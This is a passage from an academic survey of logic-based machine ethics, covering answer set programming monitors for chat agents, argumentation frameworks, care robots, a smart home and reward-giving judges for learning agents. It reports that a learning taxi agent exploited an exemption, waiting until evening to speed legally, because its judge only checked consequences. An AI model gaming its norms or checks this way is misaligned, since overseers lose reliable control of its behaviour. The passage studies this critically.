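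Nothing in the program establishes that the slogan is relevant, so clingo derives that the reply is unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, clingo no longer derives that verdict.

A reply's relevance depends on the question, but in this example the translator receives only the reply. If the customer had asked whether ProductX was environmentally friendly, the same reply would have answered her question, and the system would still have condemned it.

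When the evaluator derives neither `ethical` nor `unethical`, it asks a human expert to label the case and uses ILED to learn a new rule. But every rule that Dyoub and colleagues print has `unethical` as its conclusion. Unless the knowledge base also contains rules for ethical replies, the expert will have to label every harmless reply.

Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on "a very small set of examples", but they do not say how many and give no accuracy figures. In *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues add that the translator can handle only a few kinds of simple English sentence with a small vocabulary. They set up a website to collect more scenarios. They also rightly argue that one could prove that the system behaves correctly once somebody has specified what moral customer service is, but writing that specification is the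 hard part.

### Checking an agent while it runs

Testing an agent before release is not enough if it can learn new rules or goals afterwards. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes that agents check themselves as they run. Before an agent acts, a rule checks whether the action is allowed and ethical, given the agent's role and the context. A second kind of rule blocks actions in exceptional cases. Costantini's example is an agent that meets a criminal. In a video game, it may shoot unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout or call the police, while a police officer may make an arrest. Costantini's rules are mainly for an agent's own actions, but a judge of other agents could use context and role in the same way. The printed rules for chat agents don't mention the agent's role, so they would treat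 a doctor who praises a product the same as a salesperson who does.

Costantini also lets designers write constraints that the agent checks at regular intervals, along with a repair to carry out if a constraint fails. For example, an agent might have to keep its water supply above a threshold and block further consumption if it falls below that. The agent can miss a violation that begins and ends between two checks.

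Another constraint is meant to make the agent drop any goal that its designer didn't specify or its user didn't approve. But it begins with `ALWAYS`, and by Costantini's definitions the repair runs when the condition after that word is false, so the agent would drop the goals that were both specified and approved. Replacing `ALWAYS` with `NEVER` gives the intended result.

The designer still has to define which actions are ethical, either by hand or with the learning method for chat agents. Costantini's experiments tested only speed, not ethical verdicts. In a task that added as many as 500 items to a queue and then removed them, her constructs ran faster than plain Prolog once the queue was long.

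### Language models as translators

A parser built on a few sentence patterns fails when somebody rephrases a sentence. Similarly, according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), programs that check whether AI agents follow company policy by searching a dialogue for particular strings break down under paraphrase. Language models handle rewording much better, so several recent systems use them to translate text and leave the reasoning to a solver.

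In *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language*, Zeng (2025) uses one language model to turn what the user says into predicates. An ASP program checks these for contradictions and missing information and selects what to do next. Another language model puts the result into words.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) uses a version of the event calculus to represent each sentence of a story as an event at a certain time. A judge could use the same format to record what the customer had asked before the employee replied.

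*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) defines a restricted format for norms that a program can convert into ASP. People can write records in this format by hand or with help from a language model, with a review before use. *XAI-LAW* (2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code in ASP and also learns from legal decisions.

The most impressive scores come from a task without any moral content. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, asked nine language models to write complete ASP theories for answering questions about images and videos. The models could use a solver while they worked. These are the results for the best of the four frontier models:

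| Test set | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Computer-generated scenes of simple objects | 100% (three models) |
| GQA | Photographs | 92.8% to 98.8% (three models) |
| CLEVRER | Videos of colliding objects | 92.7% to 95.3% (three models) |

Showing the models handwritten theories for other test sets changed the scores of three frontier models by at most 3.4 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's by 3 to 19 points.

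These results suggest that the best models can now write working ASP rules, at least when they can use a solver. They are weaker evidence that models can write rules for codes of conduct. Questions such as whether a cube is to the left of a sphere have definite answers, and the models could check their rules against many of them, but nobody has a comparable set of answers for what counts as "professional".

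*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon et al., 2023) tested a similar division of labour on moral questions, though without ASP. A language model identified the morally relevant features of a case, and a symbolic model computed the judgement. On MoralExceptQA, a set of questions about when it is acceptable to break a rule, this beat the previous best accuracy by 18 percentage points and raised the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, by 20 points. The study is three years old, so its language models are well behind today's.

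### Finding out which step went wrong

When a system translates text into a program and runs a solver on it, a wrong verdict usually comes from a wrong fact, a wrong rule or a policy that people read in different ways. The solver is rarely the cause, because it derives exactly what the program supports.

To measure translation errors, a tester can run the solver on both a program that a person has checked and the language model's version. Any difference between the verdicts comes from the translation. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, allows this kind of comparison because it includes a reference program in Prolog for every question. *CompliBench* separates errors in choosing a guideline from errors in applying it. For each turn in a dialogue, the model has to identify the guideline that applies and then decide whether the agent violated it.

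Some apparent errors in translating a policy into logic are disagreements about what the policy means. If two careful people read it differently, no translation will satisfy both. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025), which splits a policy into yes-or-no questions and joins them with a logical formula, reports ambiguities in the test set it uses, ShARC.

Small error rates add up when a verdict depends on many facts. If a language model gets each fact right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten facts in a case right only about 82% of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>). Not every wrong fact changes the verdict, but even perfect reasoning afterwards can't correct the ones that do.

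In *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation*, Alviano et al. (2025) found that a language model extracted facts from text noticeably better when combined with an ASP knowledge base, especially if the model was small.

A solver can reject a translation that contradicts itself, but it will accept one that is consistent and false. The wording of the prompt can also affect the outcome. The prompt printed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) asks a language model to find moral dilemmas in a text and write the competing duties as constraints for Z3, a solver for logical formulas. It also tells the model that the duties should be mutually exclusive when possible. If Z3 finds that two duties conflict, the conflict may therefore come from the prompt rather than the text.

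### Can the accused contest the verdict?

A valid derivation from a false fact still produces a false accusation. The usual reply is that people can inspect and contest the derivation. An employee accused by the chat monitor can see the rule about slogans, point out that the customer asked about the environment, and have somebody add the missing fact. This is an advantage over a system that only returns a verdict. A language model can also explain its answer, but *Few-shot Policy (de)composition* warns that such explanations may be incorrect or may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

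Inspection can also expose bad rules. As printed, the learned rule about confidentiality has this head and condition:

```
unethical(tell(V2,infoabout(V2))) :-
    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

The first `V2` in the rule's head should be `V1`. Under the rule as written, it is wrong for an employee to tell a client about the client's own affairs.

Dyoub and colleagues write that the answer set already contains the justification for the verdict. In the slogan case, it contains the reply, the fact that the reply is a sensitive slogan, and the verdict. But the deciding factor is that the program could not derive `relevant`, and an answer set does not list what is missing from it. To show the employee what to look for, an explanation would also have to include the `not` conditions.

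Default negation also makes omissions by the translator dangerous. If a language model leaves out the fact that a slogan was relevant, the employee is condemned by default. Programmers can reduce this risk by shifting the burden of proof, as with Ben's lie, and sending unclear cases to a person:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), sensitiveSlogan(V), -relevant(V).
review(V)    :- answer(V), sensitiveSlogan(V),
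                not relevant(V), not -relevant(V).
```

A missing fact no longer leads to an accusation, but the reviewer will have more work, and the translator could still wrongly state that the slogan was irrelevant.

Letting agents contest verdicts does little to catch wrongdoers the system misses. If the translator fails to recognize a slogan, the program reports no violation, and the employee has no reason to complain. Many wrongly accused agents won't complain either, because they lack the time or don't understand the program, and a chatbot may have nobody to complain on its behalf. When a complaint succeeds, the system also has to undo the verdict's consequences, such as a lower trust score.

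The reply is therefore convincing if the monitor sends a supervisor an alert with the relevant part of the chat, but much weaker if the monitor automatically docks an employee's pay and leaves her to find the mistake.

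## Argumentation frameworks for an agent's own choices

An employee who contests a verdict answers one argument with another. Formal argumentation lets a program represent such exchanges and work out which arguments remain acceptable. Researchers in machine ethics have used it mainly to help an agent choose its own actions, and some run it on ASP solvers.

### Attack and defence on Ben's doorstep

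In 1995, Phan Minh Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. Suppose Ben has three arguments in mind while Carl waits at the door:

- `truth`: I should tell Carl where Ana is, because lying is wrong.
- `lie`: I should lie, because Carl has come to kill Ana.
- `brother`: Carl is Ana's brother and means her no harm.

Ben can't both lie and tell the truth, so `truth` and `lie` attack each other. `lie` and `brother` also attack each other, because their claims about Carl conflict. Dung's definitions use only these attacks, not the arguments' content.

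A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains every argument it defends is complete. An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together, and there are several standards for one:

- The **grounded** extension is the smallest complete set.
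- A **preferred** extension is a complete set that no other complete set contains.
- A **stable** extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The set {`truth`} is admissible because it attacks `lie`, its only attacker. It isn't complete, because it doesn't include `brother`, which it also defends. The complete sets are the empty set, {`lie`} and {`truth`, `brother`}. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and Ben would accept none of the three arguments if he relied on it. The other two sets are both preferred and stable, and each is a coherent view of the situation. If Ben had proof that Carl was Ana's brother, he could delete the attack of `lie` on `brother`, and the result would then be {`truth`, `brother`} under all three standards.

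Preferred and stable extensions can differ when arguments form a circle. If *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*, only the empty set is admissible. It is the only preferred extension, but it attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension.

### Stable extensions in two rules

An ASP program needs only two rules to find the stable extensions. The rest of this one lists Ben's arguments and the attacks between them:

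```
arg(truth;lie;brother).
att(truth,lie).   att(lie,truth).
att(lie,brother). att(brother,lie).

in(X)       :- arg(X), not defeated(X).
defeated(X) :- in(Y), att(Y,X).
```

The program accepts an argument unless an accepted argument attacks it. The accepted arguments meet both conditions for a stable extension. They are conflict-free because no answer set can contain both `in(X)` and `defeated(X)`, and they attack every argument left out because an argument is left out only if it is defeated.

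For Ben's arguments, the solver finds two answer sets, one that accepts `lie` and one that accepts `truth` and `brother`.

The circle of three has no answer set. A framework also has none if it contains an argument that attacks itself and that no other argument attacks, since that argument amounts to the rule `p :- not p`. One such argument removes every stable extension, even if it is irrelevant to the decision. Under the well-founded semantics that Pereira and Saptawijaya use for counterfactuals, the same two rules instead produce the grounded extension, which always exists.

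### Taking somebody else's insulin

Ben can use Dung's framework to find that he has two coherent positions, but it gives him no reason to choose one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, choose by ranking the values the arguments promote. In their example, Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without it. He can break into Carla's house and take hers, which she will need later. If either of them has money, they can replace Carla's insulin in time.

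The legal theorists Coleman and Christie had already disagreed about the case. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that Hal may take it even if he is penniless, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that Hal cannot be obliged to pay even when he can afford to.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon build their arguments from a template: in these circumstances, perform this action, which will bring about new circumstances, achieve a goal and promote a value. Attacks on these arguments come from seventeen critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action has a side effect that harms another value, and whether the other agent will do its part. The case has two values for each agent, life and freedom, and an agent loses its freedom when it runs out of money.

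The result is a framework of thirteen arguments. One is that Hal should take the insulin to save his own life. Another attacks it on the grounds that Carla has no money and would die. An attack fails if the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacking argument does. Factual claims have the value "truth", which outranks every other value, so nobody can reject a fact for being inconvenient.

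Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks an agent's life above the same agent's freedom. The preferred extensions then give these results:

| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if | Hal should compensate Carla if | Result if both agents count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | His life ranks above hers | He can't | Leave it |
| Only Carla | His life ranks above her freedom | He can't | Take it |
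| Only Hal | His life ranks above her freedom | Her life ranks above his freedom | Take it and compensate |
| Both | His life ranks above her freedom | Her freedom ranks above his | Take it, with or without compensating |

With equal treatment, the model's conclusion differs from Christie's when only Hal has money, because Carla's life then depends on his paying. Its conclusion is also more lenient than Coleman's when both have money.

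The result for two penniless diabetics, that Hal may not take Carla's insulin, is less secure. If their lives count equally, it is hard to see why Hal should be the one to die. The framework reaches this result because the argument from Carla's death attacks the argument from Hal's, but not the reverse, and an attack between equal values succeeds. If each argument attacked the other, there would be two preferred extensions and no answer. Many people would still agree that Hal may not save himself by taking what Carla needs to live, but their reason, perhaps that the insulin is hers, is not represented in the framework.

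### Grading Hal's options

Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore distinguish the judgement of a neutral observer who knows all the facts from what Hal can justify given what he knows. He can justify an action under a ranking of values only if that ranking supports it in every situation he might be in. They then grade the action by the ranking that it needs:

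| Hal's ranking, highest first | Grade of an action it justifies |
|---|---|
| Both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | Obligatory |
| His life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | Excusable |
| Her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | Praiseworthy |
| Her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | Supererogatory (beyond what morality requires) |
| His life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | Prudent but not permissible, if no other ranking justifies it |

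If Hal has no money, he can justify taking the insulin only by ranking his life above Carla's, so taking it is excusable. To justify leaving it, he would have to rank even Carla's freedom above his own life. If he left it and Carla turned out to have money, his death would have been unnecessary.

If Hal has money, he must take the insulin and should also pay for it. Only the selfish ranking justifies keeping his money, because for all he knows Carla has none and will die without his. Yet paying is justified by the ranking for praiseworthy acts, so it counts as praiseworthy even though it is the only thing Hal is permitted to do. The grades depend on how much Hal favours himself, which is not quite the same as how much morality requires of him.

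### Sergot's objection

Dyoub and colleagues report that Marek Sergot argued this representation doesn't work well and doesn't scale. He implemented an alternative in ASP that uses defeasible conditional imperatives, which are commands that apply under a condition and allow exceptions.

The insulin case gives some support to his objection. Each agent can be in six states, so two agents have 36 combined states and three would have 216. Someone also has to find the arguments and attacks. The computer simulation of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model needed an extra attribute for whether insulin was for sale, because the original description seemed to let Hal buy some instead of taking Carla's.

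ASP rules for the case can be very short. These three are not Sergot's, but they show the general idea:

```
would_die(carla) :- not money(hal), not money(carla).
must(hal,take)   :- needs_insulin(hal), not would_die(carla).
must(hal,pay)    :- must(hal,take), money(hal), not money(carla).
```

They reproduce the last column of the table of results, but not the columns that show how the answer depends on the ranking. A programmer who wanted a selfish or a noble Hal would have to write new rules. The short program would be better for a robot with one fixed ethics. The argumentation framework is more useful for people who disagree about the ranking and want to see where their disagreement matters.

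An example program from SWI-Prolog turns the values into goals and constraints that must all hold, "without argument", instead of ranking them. If the goals include keeping both diabetics alive, no course of action satisfies them all when neither diabetic has money.

### Why the eldercare robot gives a warning

Dung's arguments have no internal structure. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) builds arguments from rules and assumptions, and gives each assumption a contrary. An argument is a derivation of a claim, and it attacks another argument by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. Rules cannot be attacked. If Ben assumes that Carl is harmless, any derivation that Carl is dangerous attacks every argument that relies on this assumption.

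Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, use ABA to explain the choices of a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who hasn't moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. It scores each action from −2 to 2 on seven duties. In the main example, the robot's battery is full and the patient has refused medication after a reminder:

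| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All six actions score 0 on the remaining duties, which are to avoid leaving the patient without interaction and to prevent long immobility.

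The robot compares actions using a principle that an inductive logic program learned from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. The principle has ten clauses, each with a minimum difference for every duty. One action beats another if the differences between their scores meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

Subtracting the scores for charging from those for warning gives 0, −1, 2, 0 and −1, in the order of the table. The seventh clause requires a difference of at least 1 on avoiding harm and allows losses of up to 1 on commitments, 2 on doing good, and 4 on readiness and autonomy, so it ranks warning above charging. The same clause ranks warning above seeking a task. Warning also ranks above notifying because it interferes less with the patient's autonomy. No clause ranks any action above warning.

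In the ABA version, the robot may assume that an action's consequences are acceptable. One kind of rule derives the action from that assumption. Another derives that a losing action's consequences are not acceptable if the winning action's consequences are acceptable. The rules yield ten arguments for this situation, and none attacks the assumption that the consequences of warning are acceptable. The only extension therefore contains the arguments that this assumption supports, which are for warning and against charging, notifying and seeking a task. If a carer asks why the robot didn't charge its battery, it can point to the winning action and the clause that decided between the two actions.

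The robot can treat its sensor readings as assumptions too. In another example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and full, and that it is not working normally. A low reading attacks a full one, but a full reading attacks a low one only if the robot also assumes that the battery is working normally. The robot therefore concludes that the battery is low.

Charging then gains a point for readiness. As a result, charging and seeking a task each beat the other under a different clause, so the two options now attack each other, an effect that Liao and colleagues overlook. Warning still beats both.

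### What the correspondence theorem proves

Liao and colleagues prove that an action can come first in the robot's ordering if and only if the argument for it belongs to at least one extension. If only one action can come first, there is only one complete extension. The translation into arguments is therefore meant to describe exactly how the robot chooses, rather than give a plausible explanation afterwards. The proof does not establish whether the ethicists' judgements were sound or whether the principle extends well to new cases.

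The correspondence also depends on conditions that the theorem doesn't state. If any action fulfils a duty, only actions that fulfil at least one duty get an action rule. Suppose that in the original situation the robot could only charge, seek a task or stand still, and that standing still affected no duty. Under the ten clauses, standing still would beat the other two actions, but the ABA version would contain no argument for it.

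The proof also assumes that the first action in the ordering beats every other action directly. But the definitions allow a learned principle to rank three actions in a circle. Each action could then come first in an ordering, but their three arguments would attack each other in a circle, and no extension would contain any of them.

### A smart home with several consciences

The eldercare robot follows one principle. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, ask how a machine should act when several parties have a say in its morals. They name their system after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system contribute norms and claims, and the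 home combines them with what it observes:

| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't call the police. Smoking is bad behaviour, the parents should hear of it, and once they have, the police should not. |
| B | Law | Call the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally. |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police. The company should do good to its customers and not report them unless the law requires it. |
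| D | Teenager | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, it doesn't follow that it is illegal. |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational. |

B reaches the opposite conclusion from A and C, so B attacks both and both attack B. D attacks B's inference from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D by denying its assumption. This leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. If the home had evidence of medical use in place of E, the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}, and nobody would call the police.

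To choose between the two extensions, Liao and colleagues compare the values behind them. In their example, legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The extension with B promotes legality and health, while the one with A and C promotes the other four values and health. The choice then depends on how the home compares sets of values:

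- By the **democratic** principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high.
- By the **elitist** principle, a set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that none of its own values ranks below.

When the ranking covers every pair of values, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest. The democratic principle selects {B, E}, which contains legality, so the home calls the police. The elitist principle gives a tie because both sets contain health.

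Despite its name, the democratic principle goes by how values are ranked, not by how many values or stakeholders support each side. The parents and the manufacturer agree and have five values on their side, but legality would outrank any number of such values. Whoever wrote the ranking therefore in effect decides the "agreement" that the home reaches. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and suggest that choosing one may need another layer of argument. They also warn that a party who submits its norms last, knowing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

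The 2023 journal version relies less on ranking. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already settle the dilemma. If they don't, it merges the norms, so that one party's knowledge can combine with another's to produce new arguments. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context, and somebody still has to write those rules. This order is an improvement because many apparent conflicts of values may disappear once the parties share what they know.

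Jiminy also needs explicit norms and a clear description of the situation. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) writes that systems of this kind often struggle in large and uncertain environments, where an action's consequences are unclear. In his design, advisors that reason with arguments supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. An algorithm extracts the arguments automatically, so people don't have to write them all by hand. Van Berkel (2026) presented work combining norms and values, *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, at a conference on AI and law.

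### The patient who refuses medication

In the systems described so far, an attack either succeeds or fails. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) gives attacks weights and lets the user set a budget for ignoring some of them. The user can then accept conflicting arguments, provided the total weight of the ignored attacks stays within the budget.

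Ignoring attacks can also help where no stable extension exists. In the circle of three, suppose *a*'s attack on *b* has weight 2, *b*'s attack on *c* has weight 1, and *c*'s attack on *a* has weight 4. Ignoring *b*'s attack on *c*, with weight 1, makes {*b*, *c*} stable, because *c* still attacks *a*. Ignoring *a*'s attack on *b* instead, with weight 2, makes {*a*, *b*} stable.

Their moral example is another care robot whose patient refuses medication. It has two assumptions, that it should respect autonomy and that it should act beneficently. In shortened form, with arrows for "if", these are the rules that connect them to the case:

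```
give      ← risk, beneficence
dont_give ← refusal, autonomy

contrary of autonomy    ← give, refusal
contrary of beneficence ← dont_give, risk
```

Each principle supports an action that violates the other, so with a budget of zero there are two stable extensions. One contains beneficence and supports giving the medication, and the other contains autonomy and supports not giving it. If the patient hadn't refused, neither contrary would follow, and a single extension would contain both principles and support giving the medication.

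Baldi and colleagues then add weights on a scale from 0 to 10. They give the risk to the patient's health a 7 and the strength of the refusal a 9, but don't weight the principles. A derivation is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, so giving the medication has a weight of 7 and not giving it has a weight of 9. Both attacks rely on the risk as well as the refusal, so each has a weight of 7.

Their program runs on clingo and derives the attacks and weights from the rules. If we treat each principle as a single argument, a small extension of the two-rule program gives the same extensions:

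```
#const budget = 7.
arg(autonomy;beneficence).
att(autonomy,beneficence,7). att(beneficence,autonomy,7).

in(X)            :- arg(X), not defeated(X).
defeated(X)      :- in(Y), att(Y,X,_), not dropped(Y,X).
{ dropped(Y,X) } :- in(Y), in(X), att(Y,X,W), W <= budget.
```

With a budget below 7, the solver returns the same two extensions as before. With a budget of 7, it also returns one that contains both principles. The required budget is 7 rather than 14 because the program counts only the heaviest attack that it ignores. It therefore depends on the weight of the worst conflict and not on the number of conflicts, so an extension with twenty conflicts of weight 7 would need the same budget.

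The third extension supports both giving and not giving the medication, so the robot can't act on it. Baldi and colleagues want to show the conflict to a human operator rather than settle it, but they do offer a recommendation. Not giving the medication has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so they find that the case slightly favours respecting the refusal. The operator can overrule this recommendation.

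The recommendation is weaker than it looks, because one number measures a risk to health, the other measures reluctance, and nothing establishes that a point of one is equivalent to a point of the other. The program still weights the principles, since comparing the two numbers directly in effect gives autonomy and beneficence equal importance. The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity. The program takes this into account when assessing the risk but leaves the refusal at its full weight of 9, although doctors would usually ask whether such a patient is able to refuse.

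Baldi and colleagues first ask whether the robot should try to persuade the patient, but the rules only let it give the medication or not give it. The eldercare robot's warning suggests that having a third option can matter more than setting exact weights for two.

### Explanations, but no verdict on others

These systems record the reasons on both sides of a choice, so a nurse who overrules the care robot can see which principle her choice sets aside and what supported it. The Robin Hood program recorded only which principles an action passed.

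Argumentation frameworks also make part of the explanation easier. In the employee's slogan case, the answer set did not show that the verdict depended on a missing fact. In the two-rule program, by contrast, every rejected argument appears as `defeated`, and the same answer set contains an accepted argument that attacks it. To explain why an argument was accepted, the program can list its attackers and what defeated each one. The explanation still omits any argument that nobody entered. Liao, Anderson and Anderson expect that people will be more inclined to trust machines that can argue for their actions, but they report no test of this with users.

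None of the systems judges what another agent has done. The care robot can reason about whether to respect a refusal, but it cannot assess a nurse who ignored one. The smart home comes a little closer, since the parents' norm classes the teenager's smoking as bad behaviour. But the home uses this only to decide whom to tell, and does not take into account what the teenager knew or intended.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's grades come closest to a judgement of Hal, because they depend on what he could know and whose interests he puts first, but they apply to his options, not to Hal himself. If he has money, takes the insulin and pays Carla, he may have put her life above his own, or he may have put himself first and paid only because he feared the police. Someone judging him would have to find out which.

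## Joining judgements of others to arguments about one's own actions

An agent that has judged another agent still has to decide what to do about it. The Robin Hood program can find Little John unethical, but it gives Robin no way to weigh that verdict against his other reasons for acting. Argumentation frameworks let an agent weigh its reasons but don't provide a way to judge other agents. With a full combination of the two, an agent would judge another agent's conduct in light of what that agent believed, and then use the verdict as a reason when choosing its own action.

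### Proposals from the ETHICAA project

In 2017, Boissier and colleagues wrote that an ethical agent should take its judgement of another agent into account in its own decisions. The document that explains the Robin Hood program also describes an argumentation framework for an agent's own plans. The framework's six kinds of argument concern facts, plans, desires, norms, the values that an act promotes or betrays, and the values that matter in the situation.

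In their scenario, an agent monitors a patient who is endangering his health and asks it not to tell his physician. The agent would be dishonest if it promised to keep the secret and then informed the physician. The patient's privacy matters only while he is not endangering himself, so it gives the agent no reason to stay silent. None of the six kinds of argument is about whether another agent acted well, so the agent can decide whom to tell but cannot judge anyone.

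Bonnet (2016), in *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents*, also presents the judgement process and an argumentation framework one after the other. In his framework, an argument has a weight of 1, plus the weights of the arguments that defend it, minus the weights of those that attack it. An attack succeeds if the attacker is heavier than the argument it attacks. In his example, "it is forbidden to steal" attacks a desire to steal, and "it is ethical to steal when we are hungry" defends it. The desire then has a weight of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The ban also has a weight of 1, so it doesn't defeat the desire. If the agent is not hungry, that fact reduces the defence's weight to 0. The desire's weight then also falls to 0, so the ban defeats it.

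Bonnet lists how to take other agents' values and ethics into account as an open question, so his two halves remain separate.

### Judges that argue about a learner's actions

Other researchers have used argumentation to judge agents that learn by trial and error. The slides *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems* explain this choice by noting that designers may not know the correct action in advance but can judge an action once an agent has taken it. Argumentation lets them specify what they want, and reinforcement learning finds behaviour that achieves it.

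*AJAR* (2023), a framework by Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc, assigns one judge to each moral value. A judge has a set of arguments, some of which count for or against the learner's last action, while others only attack other arguments. Alcaraz explains how the judge produces a reward:

1. The learner acts, and the new state of the world determines which arguments apply.
2. The judge computes the grounded extension of those arguments.
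3. It counts the accepted arguments for and against the action. A typical reward is *pros* / (*pros* + *cons*), or 1/2 if there are none of either.
4. The program combines the judges' rewards with the reward for the learner's main task.

For example, a judge of environmental sustainability might have the argument "high gas emissions", which counts against an action. A second argument, "not often activated", counts neither for nor against the action but attacks the first, much as an excuse would. If only "high gas emissions" applies, the reward is 0. If both apply, the judge accepts only "not often activated" and the reward is 1/2.

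AJAR's designers applied it to energy distribution in a smart grid. In its code, the function that turns an extension into a reward can be replaced. Alcaraz later criticized the framework because the way it combines rewards is largely arbitrary and because judges for different values never confront each other's arguments. The framework also only partly joins judgements of others to arguments about one's own actions. Its judges only hand out rewards and don't choose between actions of their own, and "the learner did not know" could be an argument only if the state recorded what the learner knew.

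### A taxi that learns from arguments about norms

In his 2026 thesis, Alcaraz presents a successor named π-NoCCHIO, in which models of several stakeholders, called avatars, argue about each norm. In his example, the avatars of a taxi company and the police argue about whether a self-driving taxi may stop on the road. The norm forbids stopping, and "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm. "There is a parking spot nearby" attacks this exception, so the norm applies again. If the taxi stops anyway, the judge sends it a violation signal of −1.

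The taxi learns the expected reward and expected norm violations for each action. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. In one illustration, it could earn 100 points by stopping on the road for a customer, 80 by driving to a parking spot at 70 km/h, or 60 by driving there at 50 km/h. Stopping on the road and speeding each violate a norm, so it drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h.

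Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with two million learning steps. In one version, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation, partly through what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. It waited until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was therefore exempt from the speed limit.

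The judge could not object to the wait, because it evaluates only the consequences of actions. Alcaraz chose this design to make the avatars easier to write, since they don't need arguments about how likely a harm was. But a taxi with a faulty map therefore receives the same signal as one that knowingly ignores a parking spot.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* also turns arguments into rewards. Two agents take turns presenting evidence about a decision, and the outcome of their debate measures how justifiable the decision was, not whether the agent that made it is to blame.

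### Two robots and a patient who refuses

A full combination would need more than any of these systems provides. Here are four possible designs, which differ in what passes between judging and choosing:

| Design | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|
| The verdict is a premise | One fact, such as "A is at fault" |
| The verdict is an argument | The reasons for and against blaming A |
| The judge runs A's framework | A's beliefs go in, and the acts they support come out |
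| One ASP program does both | Nothing has to pass, because both parts use the same facts |

The designs and the following case are untested constructions, although the case's rules about medication come from Baldi and colleagues. Robot B sees robot A give medication to a patient who has refused it. B has information about the refusal and the risk to the patient's health. Under those rules, these facts lead to two stable extensions, one containing beneficence, which supports giving the medication, and one containing autonomy, which supports withholding it.

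A's act is therefore credulously acceptable, meaning that at least one extension supports it, but not sceptically acceptable, which would require every extension to support it. The weights favour withholding by 9 to 7, so B concludes that A did the wrong thing. B can now report A to the hospital or inform A of the refusal.

### The verdict as a premise

In the simplest design, a separate judging program gives B the fact `at_fault(a)` or `excused(a)`, and B's own framework uses it in arguments for reporting or informing. Cointe and colleagues have a moral rule of this form about being honest with a liar. Their model doesn't include a source for the belief that somebody is a liar, but an earlier judgement could supply that belief. Trust based on past verdicts can enter an agent's moral rules in the same way.

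This would suit a hospital where a central monitor judges the robots and each robot decides what to do. The two programs would only have to define a few words the same way.

The disadvantage is that B cannot question the verdict. In assumption-based argumentation, arguments can attack assumptions but not facts. In the framework by Boissier and colleagues, only a factual argument can attack another factual argument. This makes sense for "the patient is ill", because nobody should be able to deny an illness on moral grounds. But "A is at fault" is partly a moral claim, and if it enters the framework as a fact, no moral argument can attack it. B should therefore treat the verdict as an assumption, and the judging program should supply its reasons with the verdict.

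### The verdict as an argument

In the next design, B argues about A's conduct and its own options in one framework. It begins with three arguments:

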